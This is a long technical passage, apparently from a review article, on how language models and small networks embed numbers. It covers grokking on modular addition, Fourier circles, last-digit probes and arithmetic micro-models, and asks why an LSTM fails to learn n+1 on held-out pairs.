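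Take N = 12, as on a clock face, and keep only the first dial, scaled to a radius of 1. The number 12 is at (1, 0), 1 is at (0.87, 0.50), 3 is at (0, 1) and 4 is at (−0.50, 0.87). Suppose a linear layer, which can only scale and add its inputs, trains on just two pairs, "12 1" and "3 4". Only one linear map fits both:

(*x*, *y*) → (0.87*x* − 0.50*y*, 0.50*x* + 0.87*y*)

The number 7 is at (−0.87, −0.50), and the map takes it to (−0.50, −0.87), the position of 8. The map also gets the other nine held-out pairs right.

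Two pairs are enough because the vectors have only two dimensions. In *r* dimensions, it generally takes *r* pairs to determine a linear map. If the embeddings gave equal weight to all the waves, they would occupy N − 1 dimensions, and the layer would need to see almost the whole table before the rest followed. The rule carries over to unseen pairs when a few waves dominate. (Karkada and colleagues do not work out this map, but it follows from their formula.)

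### A number line with two ends

Whole numbers do not form a circle, so Karkada and colleagues also solve the case of a line with two ends, where co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance. If the numbers have positions *x* from −1 to 1, the entries of their vectors are multiples of

sin(*k*₁*x*), cos(*k*₂*x*) − *c*₂, sin(*k*₃*x*), cos(*k*₄*x*) − *c*₄, …

where the frequencies *k* are no longer whole multiples of the lowest one, and each constant *c* makes its entry average zero.

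Each wave now lacks the matching wave needed to shift it by one step. Shifting sin(*k*₁*x*), for example, requires cos(*k*₁*x*), which no entry supplies, so no single rotation adds one exactly. If co-occurrence falls off very slowly, the first entry approaches sin(π*x*/2), the same pattern that Noroozizadeh and colleagues' theory gives for a chain of linked pairs. This wave is nearly a straight line in the middle of the range, so adding one changes the entry by about the same amount for each number there. Near the ends the wave flattens, and neighbouring numbers become harder to tell apart.

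Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on months, years and US states in English Wikipedia, but not on counting numbers. For the years from 1700 to 2020, co-occurrence depended mainly on the gap between two years, and the embeddings traced the predicted curves. The curves had small kinks at the two world wars, because the many articles about those years break the symmetry. The simpler proofs assume that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table had some. The theory still predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute size.

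They also tried to recover the year from its vector. They fitted a linear formula to 60 randomly chosen years from 1900 to 2020 and tested it on the rest. Each extra wave improved the fit to the training years. With as many waves as training years, the formula fitted those years almost perfectly, but its error on the other years peaked. A penalty on large coefficients removed this peak.

Years are a favourable case because writers nearly always use them for the same purpose. The number 42 may be an age, a price, a score or a page number, so the words around it are probably a less reliable guide to its value.

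### Order without direct links

The experiment that comes closest to holding out number pairs used months. Karkada and colleagues set the association between every pair of months in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if the months co-occurred only by chance. They then derived 1,000-dimensional vectors for all 25,000 words in the vocabulary, and the months still formed a circle in the correct order.

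Other words had preserved the order, because the use of many words varies with the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions cannot reproduce every entry in such a large table, so they keep the broad patterns that many words share. With as many dimensions as words, they could have reproduced the zeros too, and the circle would have disappeared.

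A table of just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle of months. When Karkada and colleagues replaced the seasonal words with the words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order, because number words do not vary with the season.

Isolated pairs provide no shared context, so leaving out "42 43" breaks the chain of numbers. Removing every "42 43" from a large body of text would still leave the words and other numbers that appear near both 42 and 43. If numbers behave like months, their order should survive the removal, but none of these studies tested this.

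### Reading the last digit from an embedding

A slow wave indicates roughly how large a number is, but a model also needs finer distinctions to choose 43 over 44. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether embeddings reveal one of these, a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit.

They trained several kinds of network, most with about 300 million weights, on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. Each number from 0 to 999 had its own token, so the models received these numbers whole, as Demeter and Downey's LSTM did.

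Fu and colleagues first measured how strongly the embeddings repeated at each period along the number line. All the models had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and so did published GloVe vectors. The frequencies of the numbers in the text had the same spikes, presumably because round numbers are more common than their neighbours.

They then fitted a linear classifier to predict the remainder from the embedding, using nine-tenths of the numbers and testing on the rest. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for guessing. For T equally common remainders, kappa times 100 is

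100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. At T = 10, the transformer scored 85, which means that the classifier got the last digit right about 87% of the time. The LSTM was at chance, although its embeddings had an even stronger spike at period 10.

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary for reading the remainder but not sufficient. Their example gives each number an embedding with a single entry:

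*e*(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

The strength of the spike depends only on A. If B is tiny, numbers with the same last digit lie close together, and a linear classifier can separate the ten groups. If B is more than nine times A, the last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line. With ten classes, a linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals, so it classifies at most 10.9% of 1,000 numbers correctly.

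With A = 1 and B = 10, the formula gives *e*(n) = n, a perfect number line. This embedding would be ideal for learning n+1 but would score close to chance on this test, so the LSTM's score does not rule out numerical order in its embeddings. However, the LSTM's pattern of spikes closely resembled that of the plain counts, and Fu and colleagues conclude that its number embeddings captured little beyond how common each number was.

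Together, the two kinds of information can determine n+1. If the answer is within four of 42 and ends in 3, it must be 43. A model that can extract last digits can also learn the step from 2 to 3 from many numbers, much as a model that processes numbers digit by digit can. However, the classifier does not show that the ten last-digit groups are in sequence, since it could separate them whatever their order. If they are not, the model would have to learn each of the ten steps separately.

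### Where the last digits come from

To find out which features of the text the transformer needed, Fu and colleagues changed its training data or restricted how much text it could combine.

| Restriction in training | Main source of information left | Kappa × 100 for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | All of the text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | Words and a few other numbers | 77.2 |
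| At most two numbers per segment | Words and one other number | 53.0 |
| One number per segment | Words only | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Nearby text | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | Very short phrases | 51.7 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | Neighbouring tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with a run from other documents | Sequences of numbers, without their usual words | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | How common each number is | Chance |

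The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 remained under every restriction, even the random draws. Last digits became harder to read as the restrictions tightened.

Surrounding words alone gave a score of 45.0, and sequences of numbers without their usual words gave 28.8, so the transformer evidently combined several sources. The segments cut off text as well as other numbers, so the shorter context may explain some of the fall from 85.4 to 45.0. Windows of two tokens still gave 40.6, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the next token alone provides a good deal of information about a number.

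The last digit is also often readable in models trained on much more text. Fu and colleagues tested eight published models with between 124 million and 671 billion weights, and all scored above 99 for the last digit. For the remainder after division by 7, which the last digit does not help to predict, every model scored near chance except the largest, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 84.4.

The structure may make arithmetic easier to learn later. Fu and colleagues trained two of their transformers further on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, and the one first trained on the original text learned faster than the one first trained on randomly drawn numbers. Drawing the numbers randomly also removed everything else a model can learn about numbers from text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of last digits.

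### How residual connections changed the LSTM

Part of the gap between the transformer and the LSTM comes from the optimiser. The transformer that scored 85 used Muon, while the LSTM used the more common AdamW. With AdamW, which makes the comparison fairer, the transformer scored 72, still far above chance. Cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

Residual connections, which are standard in transformers, add each layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. When Fu and colleagues added them to the 12-layer LSTM, its score rose from chance to 85 for odd and even numbers and to 39 for last digits. An LSTM can therefore learn some of this structure from text.

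Fu and colleagues trace the improvement to how the embeddings vary among numbers with the same last digit. In the plain LSTM, this variation was 8,569 times as large in its strongest direction as in its weakest, and it obscured the differences between last digits. Residual connections reduced the ratio to 1,048, but Fu and colleagues do not explain why. The reason may be that residual connections give each embedding a direct route to the output, which Yao and colleagues' formula for the first steps of training is based on. A plain stack of LSTM layers has no such route, so words that follow both 42 and 43 influence the two vectors less directly.

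None of this explains why Demeter and Downey's LSTM still failed with GloVe vectors. The vectors were pretrained, so the network only had to use whatever number order they contained.

### Why GloVe vectors helped but did not solve n+1

GloVe vectors helped on real text as well as on number pairs. In Demeter and Downey's Wikipedia experiments, starting from GloVe vectors reduced perplexity on numbers from 831.2 to 640.0, while the micro-models reduced it to 480.5. Demeter and Downey did not investigate why the vectors helped. Karkada and colleagues tested a different embedding method, and Fu and colleagues looked for spikes in GloVe but did not test whether a number's last digit could be read from its vector. Any explanation therefore has to be inferred from related results.

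The network most likely improves because the vector for 42 is no longer random. If it lies near the vectors for 41 and 43, training on "41 42" and "43 44" also affects what the network predicts after 42. The invariance theorem also no longer applies, because swapping 42 and 77 would now exchange two vectors that carry different information.

The output layer probably used the GloVe vectors too, perhaps through tied embeddings, because perplexity fell. With separate, untrained output vectors, a network that treated 42 like its neighbours 41 and 43 would predict their successors, 42 and 44, instead of 43, and perplexity would rise.

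The remaining errors may occur partly because neighbouring numbers have such similar vectors. Suppose that co-occurrence follows Karkada and colleagues' exponential curve and falls by a factor of about 2.7 over every 100 numbers. If each vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, the vectors of neighbouring numbers have a dot product of 0.99. A hidden state that points exactly along 43's vector must then give 43 a logit of about 530 for 43 to reach a probability of 99%. With the random output vectors described earlier, a logit of 20 was enough. Even a small error in the hidden state would make 42 or 44 the top answer.

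The vectors may not compensate for this by encoding last digits clearly. Fu and colleagues tested word2vec and another co-occurrence method, PPMI, on the same 10 billion tokens as their transformer. Word2vec scored 29.3 and PPMI 27.1, meaning a linear classifier got about 35% of last digits right. GloVe also learns from co-occurrence counts, so its result may well be similar.

The GloVe vectors reduced the LSTM's loss by less than two bits per answer, and knowing only whether the answer is odd or even would reduce it by one bit. The LSTM may have learned the answer's approximate size, something about its last digit, or a little of both, but perplexity cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

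The LSTM may also have made poor use of the information it had. Yao and colleagues trained two small networks on addition that wraps around like a clock. Both developed structured number embeddings, but only the network with a non-linear layer learned the task. An LSTM is also non-linear, but it is flexible enough to fit the training pairs without using numerical order.

Some of the improvement may not be generalisation. The text used to train the GloVe vectors almost certainly contains lists and page numbers in which 43 follows 42, so a pair missing from the LSTM's training data had probably already appeared in that text.

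To separate some of these explanations, researchers could fit a single linear map from the GloVe vector of n to that of n+1 on some pairs, then check on the other pairs whether the vector nearest the map's output is that of n+1. If it were, the vectors would contain the rule and the LSTM would have failed to learn it. If the output were close but the nearest vector were wrong, the vectors themselves would probably be too imprecise.

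## Why tables of sums can turn from memory into a rule

A small transformer can learn to add whole-number tokens after seeing only some of the possible sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. Each number was a single one-hot token, with separate input and output vectors. The network trained on a random 30% of the 12,769 sums and eventually got nearly 100% of the others right.

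This network almost certainly learned n+1 as well. The sums *a* + 1 make up one column of the table, and only about 34 of the column's 113 entries would have been in the training data. Demeter and Downey's LSTM failed at the same task with the same kind of token. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes recurrent networks that also learn modular addition, so recurrence doesn't explain the LSTM's failure.

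### How often each number is used

In the full table, 42 is an operand in 225 sums (113 as the first number and 113 as the second, counting 42 + 42 once) and the answer to 113. A random 30% of the table still has about 67 sums with 42 as an operand and 34 with 42 as the answer. If the training data leave out 42 + 1, dozens of other sums still train the input vector for 42. In the n+1 data, 42 is an input once and an answer once, so leaving out "42 43" removes its only use as an input.

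Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, worked out how these repeated uses put numbers in order. Their simplified network adds the vectors of the two operands and passes the total to a decoder, which names the answer. Suppose the decoder gets every training sum right and never gives the same output for two different totals. Two training sums with the same answer must then have the same total. If *E*ₙ is the vector for n, training on 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 means that

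*E*₀ + *E*₂ = 2*E*₁

or, rearranged, *E*₂ − *E*₁ = *E*₁ − *E*₀. The step from 1 to 2 is the same as the step from 0 to 1.

Take ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 5, which has 21 different sums if 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 count as one. Eight of them are enough to fix the order:

- 0 + 2 and 1 + 1
- 1 + 3 and 2 + 2
- 2 + 4 and 3 + 3
- 3 + 5 and 4 + 4

Each pair of sums makes one step equal to the step before it, so all six vectors lie evenly spaced along a line. The sum 0 + 4 then has the same total as 1 + 3, and the network answers 4 although 0 + 4 was missing from training. (It would still fail on 0 + 5, because none of the eight sums has the answer 5.)

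For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that a random training set usually determines the whole line once it contains about 40% of the sums. The vectors in their trained networks began to line up at about the same percentage. A transformer doesn't have to add its input vectors, so the calculation is only a rough guide to other networks. The equations it uses come from pairs of examples with the same answer, and the n+1 data produce none because no two numbers have the same successor.

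### Generalisation long after memorisation

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report that a network can memorise part of such a table and work out the rest much later. It compares the task to a Sudoku, because the network has to fill in the blanks using symbols with no internal structure. In its best-known example, a transformer trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do equally well on the other half.

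The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained networks on part of a table showing how rearrangements of five objects combine. When they used about 25–30% of the table, each percentage point less data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most of the other training methods they tried.

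Grokking raises the possibility that Demeter and Downey stopped training too early for their models to learn n+1. To judge this, we need to know what changes inside a network during the delay between memorising examples and learning the rule.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that their network placed the numbers on circles and added them by adding angles. The circles work like the dials described earlier, but the network learned them by gradient descent. On one circle, each step from n to n+1 is 14/113 of a full turn, or 44.6 degrees. After removing full turns, 60 is at 156.1 degrees and 70 is at 242.1 degrees. These angles add up to 398.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 38.2 degrees, the position of 17.

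The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so it adds angles using a standard identity:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

For 60 and 70, this is (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2 degrees. The sine follows from a similar identity. The output layer then scores each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the result. The score is 1 for 17 and lower for every other number.

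One circle is not very reliable, because 25 lies only 3.2 degrees from 17 and scores 0.998. The network used five circles with different step sizes (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts of 113) and added their scores. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5, while 25 scores only about 1.4.

To check that the network relied on these circles, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. Other networks may use different frequencies or methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead to different circuits, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism that starts from the random initial weights.

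The rule developed well before it affected test accuracy. The network memorised its training sums in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually came to rely on the circular method for the training sums and its weights shrank, but the loss on test sums stayed high. The memorised answers then faded, and the test loss fell sharply between 9,400 and 14,000 passes.

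### Why a large table favours the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the network moves from a table to a rule after it already has perfect training accuracy. With weight decay, training minimises

prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. Larger logits make correct answers more confident and lower the first term, but they require larger weights, which raise the second. Training therefore favours whichever method produces large logits from small weights.

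A table has to store each additional sum, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. The circular rule already gives the right answer to a new sum, so it needs no change. Varma and colleagues confirmed that networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same logits on larger training sets, while networks that used the circular rule did not.

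Memorising the sums takes smaller weights than using the rule until the dataset reaches a critical size, after which the rule takes smaller weights. The theory predicts that a network that has learned the rule should lose it if it is then trained on too few sums. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table modulo 113 and then on smaller parts of it. Test accuracy fell sharply from high to near zero around a particular dataset size, and the strength of weight decay barely affected that size.

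They put the critical size somewhat below 1,500 sums, which is about 12% of the table. With 1,500 sums, each number is still an operand in about 26 of them. They trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, where the table and the rule should be closely matched. At least six ended with accuracy well above chance but far from perfect, and many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes before they generalised fully.

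This account's main weakness is that it relies on weight decay. Power and colleagues' million-step run generalised without any, although Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without some form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also favours small weights, but less strongly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slow.

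### Why weight decay does not help with n+1

The argument depends on the rule handling additional examples without the model having to learn anything more. This works for 42 + 1 if 42 and 1 already have places on the circles. In the n+1 data, every additional pair introduces a number that was not an input before, so the rule needs another vector, just as the table does. Both need more with each pair, and there is no obvious dataset size at which the rule starts to need less than the table.

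Even if weight decay did favour the rule, it could not produce a useful vector for 42 when "42 43" is missing from the training data. With separate input and output vectors, it can only shrink the untrained input vector. At the settings Nanda and colleagues used, each step multiplies an untrained vector by 0.999, leaving less than 0.005% of its original length after 10,000 steps.

Numbers that never appear as inputs end up with nearly the same vector, close to zero, so the network gives them all the same answer, which can be right for at most one of them. Longer training would therefore not have fixed the LSTM's failure in this format, and weight decay would have removed the random differences between the held-out numbers' vectors.

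The same would happen to a network that started with the correct rule. Suppose we set every number's vector by hand so that the network correctly predicts 43 after 42, then train it with weight decay on all the other pairs. The vector for 42 would fade, and the network would lose the right answer. In a table of sums, the rule survives as long as the training set is large enough. In the n+1 data, the vector for 42 fades however many other pairs there are. (With tied vectors, "41 42" would still train the vector for 42, but the missing pair would leave the chain of numbers broken, as described earlier.)

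### Tables that have no simple rule

Using each number many times is not enough for a network to generalise if the table has no simple rule. Power and colleagues trained a network on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, where each number was an operand as often as in addition. Even with 95% of the table, the network only memorised and never generalised within the allotted training time.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison more precise in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*. A Latin square is a table in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. The table for addition modulo 97 is a Latin square, but so are a vast number of tables with no simple pattern.

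They proved that for addition and similar operations, if any fixed fraction of the table is known, every network that fits the known entries with the smallest possible weights approaches perfect accuracy on the missing ones as the table grows. This describes an idealised end point of training, which real networks may not reach. For a Latin square picked uniformly at random, no method that uses only the known entries can reliably reach any fixed level of accuracy on the missing ones when the table is large.

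The experiments agree with the theory. Gu and colleagues randomly renamed the symbols in the addition table, separately for the two operands and the answers. All 30 networks they trained on these renamed tables memorised first and then generalised, with a median test accuracy of 100%. The 24 networks trained on irregular Latin squares also fitted their training data, but none got more than 0.14% of the missing entries right. This is below the 1% expected from guessing, probably because the networks often repeated a symbol from the same row or column, which a Latin square never does.

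Unlike n+1, addition keeps its pattern when the numbers are renamed. Sums that had the same answer still have the same answer after the renaming, so the network can learn the structure from the table itself.

### What determines the delay

More data shortens the delay far more than a larger network does. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations. The time to generalise was roughly proportional to

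*H*^(−0.27) × *D*^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where *H* is the width of the network, *D* the amount of data, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data made generalisation about four times faster, while doubling the width made it only about 1.2 times faster. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation between runs.

This result should not carry over to the n+1 data. Doubling the number of training sums from the same table makes each number appear twice as often, but a longer list of n+1 pairs only adds new numbers, and each number is still an input only once.

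*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) links the delay to an early stage of training in which a network's internal features have barely changed from their random start. A learner limited to such features has to train on a constant fraction of the addition table to reach a low average error. Like the earlier argument about unread numbers, the proof of this relies on the learner treating all symbols alike. Networks that have left this stage can generalise from far less.

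*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates the delay between memorising and generalising to the logarithm of the ratio between the weight norms of the two solutions. All 20 of its runs on modular multiplication showed this delay. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of 1s, networks generalised no later than they memorised. Memorising this task did not produce larger weights that later had to shrink, so the theory predicts no delay. Song and Ye compared the speeds of memorising and generalising and found that the ratio of a dataset's complexity to a model's capacity accurately predicts how long memorising takes.

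### Sums with one token per number

Training can miss a simple rule even when the table is large. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers with 300 million weights only on addition. In one experiment, they used all pairs of numbers with a sum of at most 999, so every operand and answer was a single token. There are about 500,000 of these pairs, and the models went through them roughly 1,000 times. They trained with two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, each from two random starting points.

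One AdamW run suddenly generalised about halfway through training. The other never did better than chance on the test sums. It did not fully fit its training sums either, so it failed differently from Demeter and Downey's LSTM, which memorised its data perfectly.

On average, each number is an operand in about 1,000 of the possible sums. Because sums cannot exceed 999, 42 is an operand in 1,915 of them and 999 in only two, although 999 is also the answer to 1,000 sums and the embeddings were tied. Repeated use makes the rule learnable in principle, but it does not explain why the two runs differed, since they had the same task. Whether gradient descent finds the rule can depend on the random start.

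The results were much more consistent when Fu and colleagues trained models on numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. In every run, accuracy rose smoothly to near-perfect on both training and test sums. With both optimisers, a linear classifier could predict a number's last digit from its embedding almost perfectly.

The researchers' explanation is that splitting the numbers into three-digit groups creates modular sums. If the last groups are 758 and 391, their sum is 1,149, so the model writes 149, which is the sum modulo 1,000, and carries 1. The other groups work the same way, apart from a possible carry from the right. Modular sums suit a circular arrangement, and with tied embeddings the output layer pushes the number vectors towards a circle. When the whole answer is one token and never exceeds 999, nothing wraps around. The data would then fit either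 addition modulo 1,000 or addition modulo 1,111, so they do not favour any particular circle.

A second comparison supports this explanation. On six-digit addition, the structure appeared when the numbers were split into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. Base 16 is harder to explain, because every digit of the answer is a sum modulo 16, yet the classifiers stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because 16, unlike 10, is not a product of two smaller numbers that share no factor other than 1.

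The classifiers do not measure whether a model can add. They also could not recover last digits in the single-token runs, apparently including the one that generalised. Ordinary addition does not require a model to arrange numbers in circles, since spacing them evenly along a line works just as well.

### A rule hidden among wrong answers

A network can also contain a rule that mostly doesn't show in its answers. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) took half of the table for addition modulo 113, replaced some of the answers with random wrong ones, and trained two-layer networks on the result. At the highest noise level, 80% of the answers were wrong, which left about 1,280 correct sums. Early in training, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones.

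Networks trained on such noisy data answered the test sums poorly. Liu and Lu then split each hidden neuron's weights into waves along the number line and kept only the strongest wave. The filtered network was nearly perfect on the test sums, even at 80% noise. The waves they removed were much better at reproducing the wrong training answers. The original network had therefore learned both the rule and a table of exceptions, and the exceptions had worsened its answers to other sums.

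The rule and the memorised answers were hard to separate without knowing the rule's form. When Liu and Lu tried to select the whole neurons that contributed most to generalisation, accuracy improved far less than with the filter. The rule was spread across many neurons, and the same neurons also helped to store the wrong answers.

Poor held-out accuracy therefore does not prove that a network has learned no rule, and Demeter and Downey did not look inside their LSTM for one. In the noise experiment, every number in the test sums had a trained vector, so the vectors could supply the information required for a hidden rule to work. But if the vector for 42 were untrained, no filter could recover the number's position from it.

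## Building the arithmetic into the model

Demeter and Downey bypass the untrained vector. Their program looks up the value of each number token and does the subtraction, so the network doesn't have to learn where 42 lies among the other numbers.

### How a micro-model assigns probability

Suppose the text so far mentions the year 1066 and another year may come next. The model predicts it in four steps:

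1. The network assigns probabilities to the ordinary words and to classes of tokens, such as "four-digit year".
2. A micro-model takes the last year in the text and subtracts it from every year in the vocabulary.
3. A curve fitted to the training text turns each difference into a probability.
4. The model multiplies this by the probability of the class.

If *x* is the last year, *y* a candidate and *f* the fitted curve, then

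P(*y* | text) = P(year | text) × *f*(*y* − *x*) / Σ *f*(*y*′ − *x*)

where the sum runs over all years *y*′ in the vocabulary. For 1087 the difference is 21. If the network gives the class "year" 80% and the micro-model gives 1087 a 2% share of it, 1087 gets 1.6%.

For number pairs, let *f*(*d*) be the share of training pairs whose numbers differ by *d*. Every training pair has a difference of 1, so *f*(1) = 1 and *f* is 0 everywhere else. After 42, the only candidate with a difference of 1 is 43, which therefore gets a probability of 1 whether or not "42 43" was in the training data. One training pair would have been enough. (Demeter and Downey don't say which kind of curve they used here, but a bell curve fitted to these pairs would have a mean of 1 and no width, which gives the same answer.)

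A search tried several functions, including subtraction and others that use a number's frequency, its value, or an exact conversion between units, such as miles to kilometres. For each class of numbers, it picked the combination of function and probability distribution that did best on validation text.

### Results on Wikipedia text

Micro-models lowered perplexity on numbers by 39.8% in the smaller Wikipedia collection and 28.1% in the larger one. The table compares them with the plain LSTM and a character-level model, which spells numbers one character at a time.

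| Class | Function | Small: LSTM | Small: characters | Small: micro-model | Large: LSTM | Large: characters | Large: micro-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | difference | 486.3 | 396.3 | 247.3 | 173.0 | 147.0 | 92.6 |
| Day | frequency | 76.2 | 72.6 | 70.8 | 51.7 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| Round | value | 850.0 | 806.8 | 781.7 | 307.8 | 251.1 | 277.7 |
| Decimal | difference | 10,476.4 | 6,715.5 | 6,998.0 | 11,244.6 | 7,305.5 | 9,144.2 |
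| Range | difference | 185.5 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 81.0 | 62.8 | 51.9 |
| Conversion | conversion | 351.9 | 93.3 | 33.3 | 157.4 | 129.4 | 20.1 |
| Other | value | 2,819.9 | 1,659.7 | 1,778.6 | 1,022.8 | 865.1 | 954.0 |
| All numbers | | 790.2 | 559.3 | 475.5 | 364.6 | 305.5 | 262.0 |

The gains are largest where the text follows a definite rule. A unit conversion, like n+1, has one right answer, and the micro-model for conversions saved about three bits per number on both collections. The micro-model for years saved about one bit. Those for days, round numbers and "other" contain no arithmetic on earlier numbers, and they helped much less.

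The character-level model did better on decimals and the "other" class in both collections, on ranges in the small collection, and on round numbers in the large one. Probably the previous number is little help in predicting the next one in most of these classes, while digits let a model learn about rare numbers from common ones.

Predicting the class first did little by itself. With an ordinary softmax inside each class, perplexity was 765.5 on the small collection and 332.0 on the large one. But the micro-model scores come from a blend with the plain LSTM, and Demeter and Downey describe this blending only for their own design, so averaging two models may account for part of its lead. (In the n+1 test, the micro-model must have had nearly all the weight. An equal blend with an LSTM that was guessing would have had a perplexity of about 2, not 1.0.)

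The advantage shrinks as ordinary networks get better or are trained on more text. With a stronger kind of LSTM, the improvement on the small collection was 20.1%. For place names, where the micro-models used distances on the map, the improvement fell from 62.6% on the small collection to 16.6% on the large one.

### Whether supplying subtraction is cheating

One could object that Demeter and Downey supplied the hard part, the subtraction, so the perfect scores on n+1 are not evidence that a network can discover arithmetic.

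Demeter and Downey's stated aim was to strengthen the inductive bias of language models, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well. A lookup table and a constant difference both fit the n+1 pairs, so a model that can only express the difference has to learn the rule.

The drawback is that somebody has to think of the right function. If the training pairs were doublings, such as "21 42" and "30 60", no two pairs would have the same difference (here 21 and 30), so the same micro-model would fail on held-out pairs. It would need division instead of subtraction.

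In return, the rule holds for any number the program can read. The micro-model, trained on pairs up to 100, would still output 251 after 250, provided the vocabulary has a token for 251.

### Numbers as quantities

A milder approach gives the network each number's value and lets it learn the arithmetic during training. Demeter and Downey tried this by appending each number's value to its embedding and keeping that value fixed. Perplexity on numbers fell by only 9.2%, from 790.2 to 717.9.

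The output layer may be part of the reason. To favour 43 after 42, the scores have to rise towards 43 and fall beyond it. An appended value *y* can only add a multiple of *y* to a candidate's score, so its contribution is a straight line with no peak. A peak also needs a term in *y*², as the earlier formula for a bell curve showed, and the network would have to learn that term separately for each number.

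The difficulty can disappear when the answer is also a quantity. Turcu and Fatehi (2024), in *Computational journey from numerical cognition to arithmetic ability*, modelled experiments in which honeybees and fish learned to add and subtract one. Their recurrent networks received two numbers as plain values and had to pick which of two further numbers was the sum. Networks whose units level off at high values, as real neurons do, performed well on new examples like those in training but poorly outside the training range. Teaching them the sum explicitly helped, but even the best could not add accurately on the test data. Purely linear networks learned addition and generalised very well. A linear network applies the same slope at 40 and at 4,000, so it has no separate behaviour to learn for large numbers, but it can represent only linear relationships.

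Arithmetic units were an attempt to put this linear behaviour inside a larger network. The best known is the neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU), which Trask and colleagues proposed in 2018. It computes weighted sums of its inputs, and its design pushes the weights towards −1, 0 or 1. A second path does the same with the logarithms of the inputs to multiply and divide. Given n and a constant 1 as inputs, the NALU computes n+1 for every n once both weights have reached 1. Training has to select one of these built-in operations, which proved difficult to do reliably.

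Language models also have to represent such quantities alongside words. A scheme called xVal, from 2023, gives all numbers the same learned vector and multiplies it by the number's value. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) traces xVal's main weakness to the way language models rescale their vectors inside each layer. This interferes with information stored in a vector's length, so xVal has to squeeze all values into the range from −5 to 5. If the data run up to 100,000, neighbouring whole numbers are then only 0.0001 apart. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that feeding a raw value through a small network is unstable for large numbers and insensitive to small differences. Its own designs build the value from decimal digits instead.

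Spithourakis and Riedel changed a language model's output so that it predicted a curve over the number line instead of a score for each token. They fitted 256 bell curves to the training numbers and fixed their positions and widths, so the model set only the weight of each curve. The probability of a numeral was the area under the combined curve over the values that round to it at its number of decimal places. This method reduced the median error from 22.4% to 13.6% on clinical records but raised it from 80.6% to 90.0% on scientific papers.

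Such a model gives every number some probability, including numbers absent from its training data, but is badly suited to n+1. To give 43 a probability of 99%, a bell curve centred on 43 needs a standard deviation below 0.2. With 256 curves, a model could reach that precision for at most 256 numbers. The curves also stay in fixed places, while a micro-model for years measures from the most recent year mentioned in the text. This may be why the fixed curves did 28.2% worse than a plain softmax when Demeter and Downey tried them on Wikipedia.

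### Fourier number embeddings

The dials that some networks develop by themselves can also be set by hand. In *FoNE*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave each number one dial per digit. The first dial turns once every 10 numbers, the second once every 100, and so on, and the embedding contains the cosine and sine of each angle. For 42, the first dial is at 72 degrees and the second at 151.2. Adding one to any number turns these two dials by 36 and 3.6 degrees.

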